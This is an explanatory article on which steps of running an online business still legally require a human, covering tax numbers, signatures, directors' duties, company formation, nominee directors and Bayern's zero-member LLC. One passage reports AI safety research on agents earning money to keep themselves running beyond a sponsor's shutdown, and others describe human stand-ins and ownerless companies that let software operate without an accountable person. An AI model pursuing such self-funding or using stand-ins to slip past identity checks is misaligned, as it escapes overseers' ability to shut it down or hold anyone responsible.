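# Human touchpoints still required to operate an online business

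## What a human touchpoint is

A human touchpoint is a step in running a business where a law or a platform requires a person to identify themselves, act, or take responsibility when something goes wrong. Very little of an online business's daily work still needs a person. Software can build the product, write the sales page, reply to customers and reorder stock. But before the business can take money and keep it, it needs a tax number, a bank account, a way to accept cards, and accounts with the stores it sells through. The organizations that issue these ask which person they are dealing with.

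For most of the history of online selling, there was always a human owner, so it mattered little which steps required a person. That question is harder to answer with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, email or payment software. An agent can fill in the forms, but whether they must also carry a human's name varies from step to step.

### Natural persons and legal persons

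Most legal systems recognize two kinds of person. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes natural persons, who qualify by being human, from legal persons (he says "juridical"), which are non-human entities with rights and duties granted by a state. A company, the usual example, can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also legal persons, so a legislature could in principle add AI systems. Chesterman thinks most states could do so, but that all of them should refrain for now. He dismisses Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to a robot as a publicity stunt. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system had legal personhood as of November 2026.

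A company cannot physically act, so humans act for it, and its decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders. Much of the work in later steps is meant to trace those people in advance. The tax office and the bank look for the company's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it.

Software, including an AI, can make a valid contract without being a person under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law behind most US state rules on electronic contracts. The contract must still belong to someone, and that is whoever uses the software. Chesterman compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer.

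One proposal is to let a company with no human inside it be that somebody. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that US statutes do not expressly require a human to form a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of company whose owners are called "members". The LLC's operating agreement, its internal governing contract, could then give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objected that such entities would help people evade responsibility and make illicit business easier. Even if Bayern is right about company law, his company would still need a tax number and a bank account, and the bodies that provide those have their own rules.

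### Four things a rule may demand

"A human must do this" can mean several different things, and an AI's prospects differ with each.

A human touchpoint is often a requirement to prove identity. An individual who wants to sell apps through Apple's store must give a legal name, phone number and address, and sometimes a government identification number or a picture of a photo ID, according to Apple's *Identity verification*. The check requires information about a person, but that person need not understand the business or have much to do with it.

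A signature or attestation requires more of a person, who declares that something is true or agrees to be bound by it. Rules often specify who may sign. A US business uses Form SS-4 to apply for its federal tax number, the Employer Identification Number (EIN). *Instructions for Form SS-4 (12/2025)* (2025), the current guide from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, requires a corporation's signer to be its president, vice president or other principal officer. An unincorporated organization's signer must be an authorized member or officer who knows its affairs. Some signatures must still be handwritten. In November 2025 the IRS clarified in its staff manual that it will not accept an electronic signature on this form when the applicant authorizes disclosure to a third party.

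Liability to punishment works differently because it is a lasting condition of a person rather than a task they perform. The EIN application warns that false information may bring penalties, but this can deter only someone who can pay a fine or go to prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that AI systems have neither bodies nor feelings through which punishment could make them obey. Giving an AI system legal personality would not solve this. Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, even though the car owns nothing.

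Finally, a rule may call for presence or judgment, as in a phone call, a review or a hearing. A business with no residence, office or agency in the United States cannot apply for an EIN online. It can apply by fax, mail or telephone, but a caller must have authority to receive the number and be able to answer questions about the form. If the person enrolling an organization with Apple is not its owner or founder, Apple asks for a reference who can confirm that person's authority. An AI might well handle such a conversation competently, but whether it has the standing to do so is unresolved.

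These demands come together and depend on each other. Identity details alone don't make anyone liable, and a signature is of little use if nobody can find the signer.

### Law and contract

Legislatures and agencies create some touchpoints. Federal tax rules require the EIN application to name a natural person who controls the business, and a false answer is an offense. Platforms create other touchpoints through their terms. Apple's *Program enrollment* requires an organization to be a legal entity, so that it can enter contracts with Apple, and to have a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit business identifier from Dun & Bradstreet. An applicant who doesn't meet these requirements has broken no law, but Apple won't open the account. Apple can also change the requirements whenever it likes.

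Many demands are both contractual and legal. Stripe, a payment processor (a firm that handles card payments for merchants), collects and verifies information about the individual or company that receives the money, and says it is required to do so. This is called "know your customer", or KYC. The merchant complies as a condition of the account, but Stripe has a legal duty to impose that condition, so it could not waive it for a customer it trusted. The distinction will matter for predictions, because a platform can quickly drop a purely contractual demand if it decides that AI sellers are good business.

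### One business, from formation to first tax return

Suppose Dana, who lives in Delaware, wants to sell a paid hiking app for iPhones and a line of printed trail maps. She forms a one-member LLC, gets an EIN, opens a bank account, and enrolls with Apple. She sells the maps on a large online marketplace and on her own website, where Stripe takes card payments. Some months later, a customer disputes a charge. The following spring, she files her taxes.

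| Step | Who demands a human | What the human does | Once or repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the LLC | Delaware, by law | Signs a short certificate and gives a human contact to the registered agent, who receives legal papers for the company | Once, then a yearly tax |
| Getting the EIN | IRS, by law | Names herself as the person in control, with her Social Security number | Once; reports a change within 60 days |
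| Opening the bank account | The bank, under federal law | Proves her identity and gives her details as owner | At opening; again if the bank reviews the account |
| Enrolling to sell the app | Apple, by contract | Shows that she may bind the LLC and accepts the license agreement | Once, with a yearly fee; again if the account holder changes |
| Taking cards on the website | Stripe, by contract, with a legal duty behind it | Gives details of the LLC, its representative and its owner, sometimes with a scan of an ID | At the start; again if details change or Stripe needs more |
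| Selling maps on the marketplace | The marketplace, under federal law once sales pass a threshold | Gives her name, tax number and bank details | At the start; yearly confirmation above the threshold |
| Answering the disputed charge | Nobody insists on a human; the processor's contract sets a deadline | Sends evidence or loses the money | At every dispute |
| Filing the tax return | IRS, by law | Reports the profit on her own return and signs under penalty of perjury | Every year |

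Apple's enrollment page groups "single-person business" with sole proprietors, who must enroll as individuals and appear in the store under their own legal names. The page also lets legal entities enroll as organizations. A one-member LLC is a legal entity, so Dana seems to qualify as an organization, and customers would then see the company's name instead of hers. The membership costs 99 dollars a year. If she enrolls through Apple's own app, it renews automatically until someone cancels it, so nobody has to act each year.

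Company law treats Dana's LLC as separate from Dana, but the IRS by default ignores a one-member LLC for federal income tax. The LLC's income and expenses go on Dana's own return, which Dana has to sign each year, however much of the business software runs.

A touchpoint marked "once" in the table may also need attention again. Stripe does not ask again for details it has already verified unless they change, but it can restrict what an account may do if a requirement is left unmet. A company that passed every check in its first month can later lose its ability to take payments if nobody replies to a request.

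### Three cases

Whether an AI could run Dana's business is really three questions, because it depends on who Dana is.

The human who runs the business may be a willing one. An AI agent does most of the work, but she knows what the company sells, reads what she signs and answers when the bank calls. For her, the touchpoints are only a nuisance. The IRS estimates that an average EIN applicant spends an hour and 17 minutes learning about the law or the form, another hour and 26 minutes preparing and sending it, and just under six hours on recordkeeping. An agent can do much of this for her.

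A human touchpoint may also be a stand-in, a person who lends a name, face or signature to a business that someone or something else controls. The arrangement can begin honestly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of staff, gives them initial instructions and then does not oversee them, while the agents report results that look promising. It is uncertain whether a court would hold that founder liable for what the agents do. At the other extreme, the stand-in never had any connection to the business beyond being named in its paperwork.

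There may also be no human at all. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that pays for and sustains its own operation without continuing human participation, but does not claim that a complete one exists. Today's agents typically run on accounts, computing power and payment arrangements supplied by a human sponsor. They have no natural-person identity to present to a bank, and the law assigns liability for their acts to developers, deployers or operators. A system can also lose its human owner through neglect. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them out and collects subscriptions. If the record of its ownership were lost, the program would keep running, and the tax authority would have nobody to tax. Fagan would award such a system to whoever first takes control of it, so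 that it has an owner again.

The EIN application asks for a "responsible party", whom the IRS defines as the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity. Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be a natural person. That person should have enough control over the entity's money to be able, "as a practical matter", to direct the business and dispose of its funds.

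The line is easy to draw when the human is willing. If Dana provides her real name and number, it doesn't matter that an agent types them in.

A form that names a stand-in looks the same, and the IRS may well issue the number in the same way. On a plain reading, the definition depends on what a person is able to do, not on how closely she watches the business. An inattentive founder who could still empty the account and close the company tomorrow therefore probably qualifies. Someone who lent a name and has no access to the money does not, so the entry is false. In that case the step has not stopped the AI, but it has left a false statement on file and exposed a human to penalties for it.

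An honest EIN application fails if there is no human to list as the responsible party, because the IRS requires a name. A foreign applicant who cannot obtain a US taxpayer number may write "foreign" or "N/A" in the space for that number, but there must still be a person to name. The problem is harder if Dana dies or walks away after the EIN has been assigned. Someone must then report a new responsible party within 60 days, but nobody is left to file the report or be named in it. The company still keeps the EIN, which the IRS treats as permanent once assigned.

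AI safety researchers care about this last case because an AI with money could pay to keep itself running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) lists the ability to earn or seize money and computing resources autonomously among the capabilities that could undermine human control of AI, alongside evading oversight and conducting cyberattacks. According to the paper, present capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It also reports that some agents already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Qu and colleagues note that a sponsor can stop an agent by shutting down its process or revoking its credentials. An AI that could earn and hold money without a human would have no sponsor able to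 cut off its resources.

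## Signatures and duties of a named person

A signature links a person to a document and shows that they meant it to take effect. Its form has never mattered much. For example, *E-Signatures* (2001) reports that the older US commercial code accepted any symbol that a party adopted "with present intention to authenticate a writing". If Dana, the map seller, types her name at the bottom of an order for paper, she has signed it, but typing her name into a search box is not signing because she doesn't intend to authenticate anything.

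Signature requirements are the oldest human touchpoint for an online business. US legislatures began letting software meet them for ordinary contracts more than 25 years ago. A smaller group of documents still requires a particular person's signature, and that person has some duties even if she never signs anything.

### Contracts made by software

In 1999, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws offered US states a common set of rules for electronic dealings, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. By 2021, 49 states and Washington, D.C. had enacted versions of it, according to the law firm Troutman (2021), and New York had its own statute making electronic contracts enforceable. Congress adopted a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce in the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN, 2000). Under either act, a court cannot reject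 a contract merely because it is electronic.

Both acts also cover "electronic agents", which are programs that start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it at the time. The drafters in 1999 had in mind a bookseller's website and a carmaker's ordering system. Under the Uniform Act, two such programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the same words in current state law. So if Dana's stock program orders paper from a supplier's program at three in the morning, the contract binds both businesses.

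A contract is supposed to rest on intention, and a program has none that the law recognizes. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in its official comments that the intention comes from the people who program and use the machine, and that the program is their tool. Under the comments, a purchase order is a person's act whether she types her own name on it, an employee types it with her permission, or her computer issues the order in her name when stock runs low. E-SIGN likewise protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Software is not a person in law, so it never becomes a party to the contract.

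Neither act requires a private business to deal this way. A supplier's contract may still call for a handwritten signature or a phone call, and then a person has to be involved.

The idea of a tool fits a reordering program well but an AI agent less so, since the agent may choose the supplier, negotiate the price and accept terms that its user never imagined. The 1999 comments anticipate programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and leave courts to adapt the definition if such programs appear. New wording does not seem close. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* lists seven new projects, none of which concerns electronic agents. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* hypothesizes that the existing acts can handle many of the problems. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also starts from the existing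 statutes when it asks who pays for a shopping agent's mistaken purchase.

Under the Uniform Act, a customer who types 100 maps instead of 10 can undo the order if Dana's software gave no chance to correct the error, provided the customer reports it promptly, deals with the goods as instructed and has not benefited from them. A business whose own software makes a mistake has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake, which may not help. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that one firm's program had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges asked what the programmer had known and believed, found no knowledge of a mistake, and refused to treat the trades as void. The programs in that case followed fixed rules. When a system has worked out its own pricing, it is much less clear whose knowledge a court should examine.

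Businesses have also tried to avoid responsibility for their software, so far with little success. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

Attribution requires a person behind the program. The ownerless newsletter that Fagan imagined could keep offering subscriptions, but nobody would be on the other side of the contract. Subscribers might not notice while the newsletter kept arriving, but they would find out when they wanted a refund.

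### Documents that need an individual

E-SIGN removed the need for paper but left other requirements in place. If a statute requires an officer's signature, an officer must still sign, but can do so electronically. The same applies to oaths. A notary can sign electronically but, according to the commissioners' comments, must still be in the room with the signer. Most states have since allowed notaries to do this by video, though both people must still take part.

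Three documents show how much the requirements differ.

| Document | Who may sign | What a false one can cost |
|---|---|---|
| US corporate income tax return | The president, vice president, treasurer, assistant treasurer, chief accounting officer or another authorized officer | Up to three years in prison and a fine, if the falsehood is willful |
| UK company accounts | A director, on behalf of the board | A fine for directors who knew that the accounts broke the rules, or were reckless about it; up to two years in prison for knowingly filing a false document |
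| US copyright counter-notice | The user whose material the platform took down | Up to five years in prison for perjury, and damages to those it harms |

Dana's one-member LLC does not normally file a corporate tax return, but it would if she chose to have it taxed as a corporation. The officer who signs the return declares, under penalty of perjury, that she has examined it and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. An AI could keep the books, complete the return and send it, but it could not examine the return for her, because the declaration is about what she did and what she believes.

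That wording also protects careless signers, because the felony applies only to someone who does not believe the return is true. An officer who wrongly trusted the software is therefore hard to convict, although deliberately avoiding the truth is no defense. Her company may still owe tax, interest and civil penalties. Under federal law, a person's name on a return is initial evidence that she signed it, so someone who lent her name and says she never saw the return has to produce evidence of her own.

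In the United Kingdom, a company's board approves the annual accounts and one director signs them. The copy filed with Companies House, the public register, must state that director's name but does not need a signature. An AI could prepare everything up to the board's approval.

The Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011) is more explicit than most about how closely directors must read what others have prepared. The property group Centro had published accounts for 2007 that listed about two billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Its directors had relied on staff and outside auditors, but a federal judge held that they had to read and understand the accounts themselves, in light of what they already knew about the company's debts. The decision does not bind British courts, and the judge imposed no penalty on the non-executive directors beyond a public finding that they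 had broken the law. But the reasoning easily extends to a director who approves accounts from an AI because its accounts have always been right before.

The copyright counter-notice is the document a small online seller is most likely to need in a hurry. Suppose a rival tells the marketplace that Dana copied the rival's trail map, and the marketplace removes her listing. Under US copyright law, she can reply with her name, address and telephone number, her consent to be sued in federal court, and a statement under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith the removal was a mistake. The marketplace then restores the listing after 10 to 14 business days, unless the rival sues.

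An AI could write a good counter-notice in seconds. The platform checks whether the required parts are present, and nothing in the procedure tests who wrote them, but the good-faith belief must still be Dana's. Prosecutions for perjury here are rare, and the civil remedy is useful only if the name on the form identifies someone who can be held liable. In *Automattic v. Steiner* (2015), a federal court in California awarded about 25,000 dollars over a false takedown notice, the document a counter-notice answers, against a defendant who never appeared.

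### Duties that need no signature

Some people become liable because of the position they hold. A US employer withholds income tax and social security contributions from wages and must pass them to the government. If it does not, section 6672 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the IRS collect the full unpaid amount from any person who had the duty to pay it over and willfully failed to. To decide who had that duty, the IRS and the courts look at who could sign checks, hire staff and choose which creditors to pay. An owner who knows that the tax is due and pays the landlord first has usually acted willfully, even without meaning to cheat. Several people can be liable for the same debt, and bankruptcy does not clear it.

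Payroll software already calculates and sends payroll tax payments, and an AI could do the whole job, but it cannot take over the liability when a payment fails. A business run by AI agents may have no employees, in which case section 6672 would have no payroll taxes to apply to. Sales tax is the more likely risk for such a business, since many states hold individuals personally liable for tax that a company collected from customers and kept.

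Directors owe duties of care and loyalty even if they don't read the company's papers. UK law holds a director to the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience the job calls for, and expects more from a director who has more. Directors may delegate work, but in the litigation after a single trader in Singapore ruined Barings Bank, the English courts held that they must still supervise it. An AI can write the board papers and monitor the accounts, but delegating to it will probably not protect a director who doesn't know how to tell whether it is doing this properly.

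The characteristic British sanction is disqualification. A court can ban an unfit director of an insolvent company from running companies for two to 15 years. Anyone who breaks the ban risks up to two years in prison and becomes personally liable for debts a company incurs while they are helping to manage it.

Delaware law is less strict about LLCs. The members can use their operating agreement to remove the fiduciary duties of whoever manages the company, but not the basic duty of good faith in carrying out the contract. Dana could therefore do without most of this touchpoint.

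The owner of an LLC needs a lawyer if someone sues the company in federal court. She may represent herself as an individual, but she may not represent the company. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the US Supreme Court said it had been settled for the better part of two centuries that a corporation may appear in federal court only through licensed counsel. A federal appeals court in New York applied the rule to one-member LLCs in 2007. Most state courts have a similar rule, with exceptions, notably in small-claims courts, where an officer or employee can often speak for the business. If nobody appears for the company, it can lose by default.

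A business's lawyer must sign each court filing, and her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief without checking the court decisions it cited, which ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Unlike most touchpoints, this one doesn't require the human to own or control anything. An AI-run business could hire a lawyer if it could pay her and she was satisfied that someone had authority to instruct her.

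### Customers who ask for a human

Most of these rules predate the internet. The right of a customer to reach a human is newer, and in Europe it is growing.

Spain's customer-service law, Ley 10/2025 of 26 December 2025, allows a company to use chatbots and answering machines, but not as the only channel (BOE, 2025). A customer who contacts the company by telephone or electronically can ask for personal attention at any point from the main menu onward. Personal attention means a natural person who gives some identification and answers in real time. The company must meet 95 percent of these requests in under three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a human supervisor or a quality department, and the company must prove its compliance.

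The size limits leave Dana out. The law covers basic services, such as energy, water, passenger transport and post. It also covers other consumer businesses that had at least 250 workers, more than 50 million euros in turnover or a balance sheet above 43 million euros in the previous financial year. Any one of the three is enough, and it does not matter where the company is based. A company with no employees and 60 million euros in sales therefore could not run its Spanish customer service with AI alone. It would have to hire people or pay a contractor that employs them.

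Reports differ on when the law applies. Mora (2026), in *El Gobierno lo hace oficial*, says it takes effect on 28 December 2026, with fines of up to one million euros. According to Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026), it has been in force since late December 2025, and companies have twelve months to adapt. The preamble mentions six months, but Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, also gives a year, ending on 28 December 2026. How well the law works in practice is therefore unknown.

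The European Union has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance, such as bank accounts, loans and insurance. Directive 2023/2673 required member states to apply it from 19 June 2026. If the seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot, a consumer can ask for a human before agreeing to the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. This rule doesn't cover Dana either, because she sells maps.

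EU data-protection law applies to smaller firms too. Since 2018 it has let people contest certain decisions that software makes about them with no human involved, and ask for a person to intervene. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, as a refusal of credit does.

These rules require a human to do some of the work, whereas a tax return needs a human only to add a declaration to work that software has done. An AI can sort the calls, draft the answers and show the operator the customer's history, but a synthetic voice does not meet the legal requirement. No particular person has to take the call, so a large company can meet the duty by hiring.

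### Punishing people and fining companies

Many of these rules rest on the claim that the threat of punishing a person deters misconduct that fines on companies do not. The theoretical case is strong for small companies. Suppose a fraud earns a million dollars and the authorities detect one in ten. The fine must exceed ten million dollars for the fraud to lose money on average, but a company with only one million dollars cannot pay that. The law professor John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in 1981. A prison sentence is not limited by the company's assets, and a ban on a person still applies after the company closes.

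There is decent evidence that fines on companies are often ineffective. In 2018, British ministers reported that the nuisance-call regulator had collected only a little over half the value of the fines it had imposed since 2010. Some companies went into liquidation, and their directors could start again. That December, Parliament gave the regulator the power to fine directors personally.

There is less evidence that personal liability fixes the problem. For decades, Section 6672 has made individuals liable for unpaid payroll taxes, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that more than 1.6 million businesses owed over 58 billion dollars in such taxes. Nobody knows how much larger the debt would have been without the threat. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review of the wider research by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found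 little sign that legal penalties alone deter either companies or individuals. Combinations of measures, such as inspections and penalties, worked better. The claim looks right for companies that can vanish but unproven as a general rule.

It also assumes that the person who faces punishment controls the conduct. Dana does, so the threat gives her a reason to check what her agents file. A stand-in may have no idea what the business is doing, and her ignorance can help her if the offense requires knowledge. The threat can still make people less willing to lend their names, if they hear about the risk and believe it is real.

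UK law imposes many directors' liabilities on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors habitually follow. Someone who runs a company through a stand-in can therefore still be held liable. But the definition covers only persons, so if the instructions come from an AI that no human controls, only the stand-in can be held liable.

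## Forming a company from a distance

A director's duties are a human touchpoint only where a company must have a director, and many companies don't need one. By the early 2020s, people could form a company in Delaware or London without leaving home or proving who they were. Most countries' laws still required at least one natural person to be in charge of the company. US law on LLCs did not, which led Shawn Bayern to argue that software could run an LLC with no humans in the company.

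### From name to certificate

Dana lives in Delaware, but she could have formed the same LLC from Lisbon. She picks a name not already on the state's register. She then needs a registered agent, a person or firm with a Delaware address that accepts lawsuits and official letters for the company. Someone living abroad cannot fill this role herself, so firms sell the service for a yearly fee. The agent must have someone available to receive court papers, but one office can do that for many companies. In 2012 the *New York Times* counted 285,000 businesses at a single agent's address in Wilmington.

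Someone must then sign the certificate of formation. The signer is called the organizer for an LLC and the incorporator for a corporation, and doesn't have to own or manage the company. Delaware's certificate for an LLC needs only the company's name and the agent's name and address, so the owners don't have to be named. Formation firms often sign for their customers, so the only human name on the public record may be that of a firm employee who has no further involvement with the company.

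The organizer sends the certificate with a fee, which was 90 dollars in the early 2020s and later rose to 110. The company exists once the state's staff confirm that the name is available, the document is complete and the payment has arrived. In those years they did not ask for a passport or check whether the signer was a real person.

An LLC's operating agreement stays private. The model law behind many state LLC statutes requires only a filing with basic details such as name, address and agent (Bayern, 2019, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*).

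Delaware requires an LLC to have a human contact, which is a light but continuing duty. The LLC must give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive the agent's messages. This person can be an owner, an employee or a "designated agent" hired for the purpose. If the LLC names no one, the registered agent may resign, and the state cancels the LLC if it does not find another agent in time.

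The British registry, Companies House, was no stricter. Kevin Brewer, who sold company formations, set out to show this in 2013 and 2016 by registering companies with well-known politicians as directors without their consent. Companies House had no procedure for checking with them. In 2018 Brewer became the first person in the UK convicted of filing false company information, and he paid about 12,000 pounds in fines and costs. The registry charged 12 pounds for an online formation until May 2024 and has charged 100 pounds since February 2026. It has required new directors to verify their identity since November 2025.

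Germany and Estonia check founders' identities at the start. The founders of a GmbH, the usual form of small company in Germany, must sign before a notary, who verifies their identities. Since August 2022 they have been able to do this by video, but they still speak to a human notary. Estonia's e-Residency program, which opened in December 2014, gives foreigners a digital identity card for signing Estonian documents online. The police vet each applicant and take fingerprints, and the applicant collects the card in person. The cardholder can then form a company online in a few minutes.

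An AI could do nearly all the work on the Delaware form, including choosing a name, comparing registered agents, filling in the certificate and paying. It could not be the organizer, because the statute calls for a "person", but it could pay a formation firm whose staff routinely sign certificates. The employee who signed would be the human touchpoint and would know nothing about the business.

### Where the law insists on a human

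Even if a registry forms a company without asking any questions, the company may be breaking the law from its first day if it has no human director. The table gives the rules as of December 2026.

| Company | Who must be a natural person | Local presence |
|---|---|---|
| UK private company | At least one director (since October 2008), aged 16 or over; other directors may be companies | A registered office; directors can live anywhere |
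| Delaware corporation | Every director | A registered agent |
| Delaware LLC | Nobody who owns or manages it; only the contact for the registered agent | A registered agent |
| Wyoming LLC | Nobody who owns or manages it | A registered agent |
| German GmbH | Every managing director | A business address in Germany |
| Singapore private company | Every director | At least one director who ordinarily lives there, and a resident secretary |
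| Hong Kong private company | At least one director (since March 2014) | A secretary who lives or has an office there |
| Estonian private company, formed through e-Residency | Every member of the management board | A licensed contact person if the board works from abroad |
| British Virgin Islands company | Nobody; directors may be companies | A licensed registered agent |

The rows for Delaware corporations and LLCs follow a wider pattern. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University law review, finds that US law requires the managers of corporations to be natural persons, while other kinds of firm can be managed by legal persons, such as companies. A Delaware LLC can therefore have a Wyoming LLC as its manager and a British Virgin Islands company as its only member. There is usually a human somewhere up the chain of managers and owners, but these statutes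 don't require anyone to identify that person.

The UK lets a company serve as a director of another company as long as at least one director is human. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but a decade later ministers had still not brought the ban into force. The human director can live in any country and need not have met the other directors. A willing owner such as Dana can meet the requirement for a human director for free by appointing herself. It is an obstacle for an AI without a human, and the usual way around it is to hire someone.

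### Directors for hire

A nominee is a person or firm formally appointed as director or owner on behalf of another. Nominees are lawful in most countries and have ordinary uses. A bank may hold shares in its own name for thousands of investors, and a foreign parent may need a local resident on the board of a new subsidiary. A nominee shareholder appears on the register while someone else has the right to the dividends. A nominee director generally signs what the client asks, under a private contract that commits the client to covering any losses the director incurs.

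That contract doesn't reduce the director's duties to the company. In the UK and Singapore, the duties described in the previous section apply in full to people who serve as directors as a favor or for a fee. A nominee who never reads the accounts is a bad director, regardless of what the client agreed to. A stand-in doesn't have to hold a formal post, and many nominees aren't stand-ins in any troubling sense, because the bank, the registry and the tax office all know whom they represent.

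Rules that require a local director create much of the demand for nominee directors. A Singapore company owned from abroad needs a resident director on the day it forms, and firms there sell this service as part of their incorporation packages. Since June 2025, Singapore has barred anyone from serving as a nominee director as a business unless a registered corporate service provider has arranged the appointment and judged the person fit for it. Companies must also tell the registry which of their directors are nominees.

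Since May 2015, a New Zealand company has needed at least one director who lives in New Zealand, or who lives in Australia and is a director of a company there. Before then, directors could live anywhere, and the use of nominees had embarrassed the country. In December 2009, Thai officials in Bangkok searched a cargo plane and found weapons from North Korea. SP Trading, a New Zealand company with a nominee director, had leased the plane. GT Group, a formation firm, had set up the company.

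A residence rule gives the police someone local to contact, but it doesn't ensure that this person knows anything about the company. A nominee director of forty companies probably knows little about most of them. Identity checks matter more for an AI, because a regulated nominee firm has to identify its client before providing a director. An AI with no human behind it would fail this check if the firm follows the rules.

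### Asking thousands of firms for a shell company

Many firms that form companies did not check their customers' identities as the rules require. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. In practice, it expects these firms to ask for something like a certified copy of a passport. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman treat these firms as the main influence on whether the standard works, because registries checked so little. The book focuses on shell companies, which have no real business of their own and exist to own things or move money.

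The researchers tested the firms by email. With a team of assistants, they posed as 21 invented customers, according to Jason Sharman's account in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,400 requests to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, with the main round in 2011 and 2012. In a plain version of the email, an apparently ordinary businessperson asked for a company and some privacy. Other versions added a randomly assigned detail: a customer profile that hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, a mention of the international rules or the US tax authority, or an offer to pay extra.

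EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that 48 percent of the replies did not require proper identification, and 22 percent did not request any identity document.

The ranking of countries surprised the researchers too. Firms in tax havens followed the standard far more often than firms in rich countries, and firms in some poor countries also did better than those in rich ones. According to EGAP, an untraceable company is three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a developed country. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes a radio journalist who ordered one company in Belize and one in Delaware in 2012, and only the Belize firm asked who the customer was.

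Most of the details added to the emails made firms less careful or had mixed effects. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) reports that hinting at terrorism or mentioning the US tax authority led to fewer offers of an anonymous company, but also to fewer requests for proper identification. Both could fall because a nervous firm could refuse or not answer. Offering extra money made firms less careful. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) ran a related test on 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in tax havens responded to a reminder about international law.

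One plausible reason for the ranking is that offshore centers had spent years under threat of international blacklists and had started licensing formation firms, which could then lose their licenses. The United States applied similar pressure abroad but not to its own industry. No federal law required American formation firms to identify their customers, so a Delaware firm that asked for no identification fell short of the international standard without breaking US law. In 2016, the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest grade for company transparency. A federal register of company owners opened in 2024, but the government exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025.

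An email study is good evidence about first replies. The researchers assigned the added details at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to those details. They could not assign countries at random, so the ranking describes how firms behaved but does not establish why. The researchers also did not buy the companies. A firm that asked for nothing in its first email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale, and one that did ask might have accepted a bad scan. When a firm did not reply, the researchers could not tell whether it was suspicious or busy. The study also ends before the customer tries to open a bank account, which many anonymous companies would presumably have been unable to do.

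The same group later tested banks. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that they wrote to thousands of banks and other intermediaries, posing as low- and high-risk customers, and found that institutions kept accepting clients who should have worried them. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, paired a repeat of the formation experiment with a record of how each country's rules changed between 1990 and 2015, because strict laws don't guarantee strict replies to email inquiries.

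The researchers' invented customers had no faces, voices or identity documents, and about half of the firms that answered did not require proper proof of identity. An AI writing the same emails in 2012 would have had the same success, though the firms would still have assumed that a human was asking.

### A company whose last member leaves

Bayern goes further and asks whether the company needs a human at all after its formation. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began by observing that Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend something of value without a bank, which would be legally required to collect names. A program could sell file storage, pay for its own computing and keep the surplus. It could even run a network of vending machines by paying people to fill them. Such a program can't own a machine or sue a supplier by itself, but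 Bayern thought an LLC could give it that ability.

His method has four steps.

1. A human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it runs on, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

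Lawyers have few objections to the first three. Courts once regarded even single-owner companies as a dubious loophole, but nobody does now. Courts enforce agreements vaguer than one to follow a program's output, and the founder can make hers as precise as she likes.

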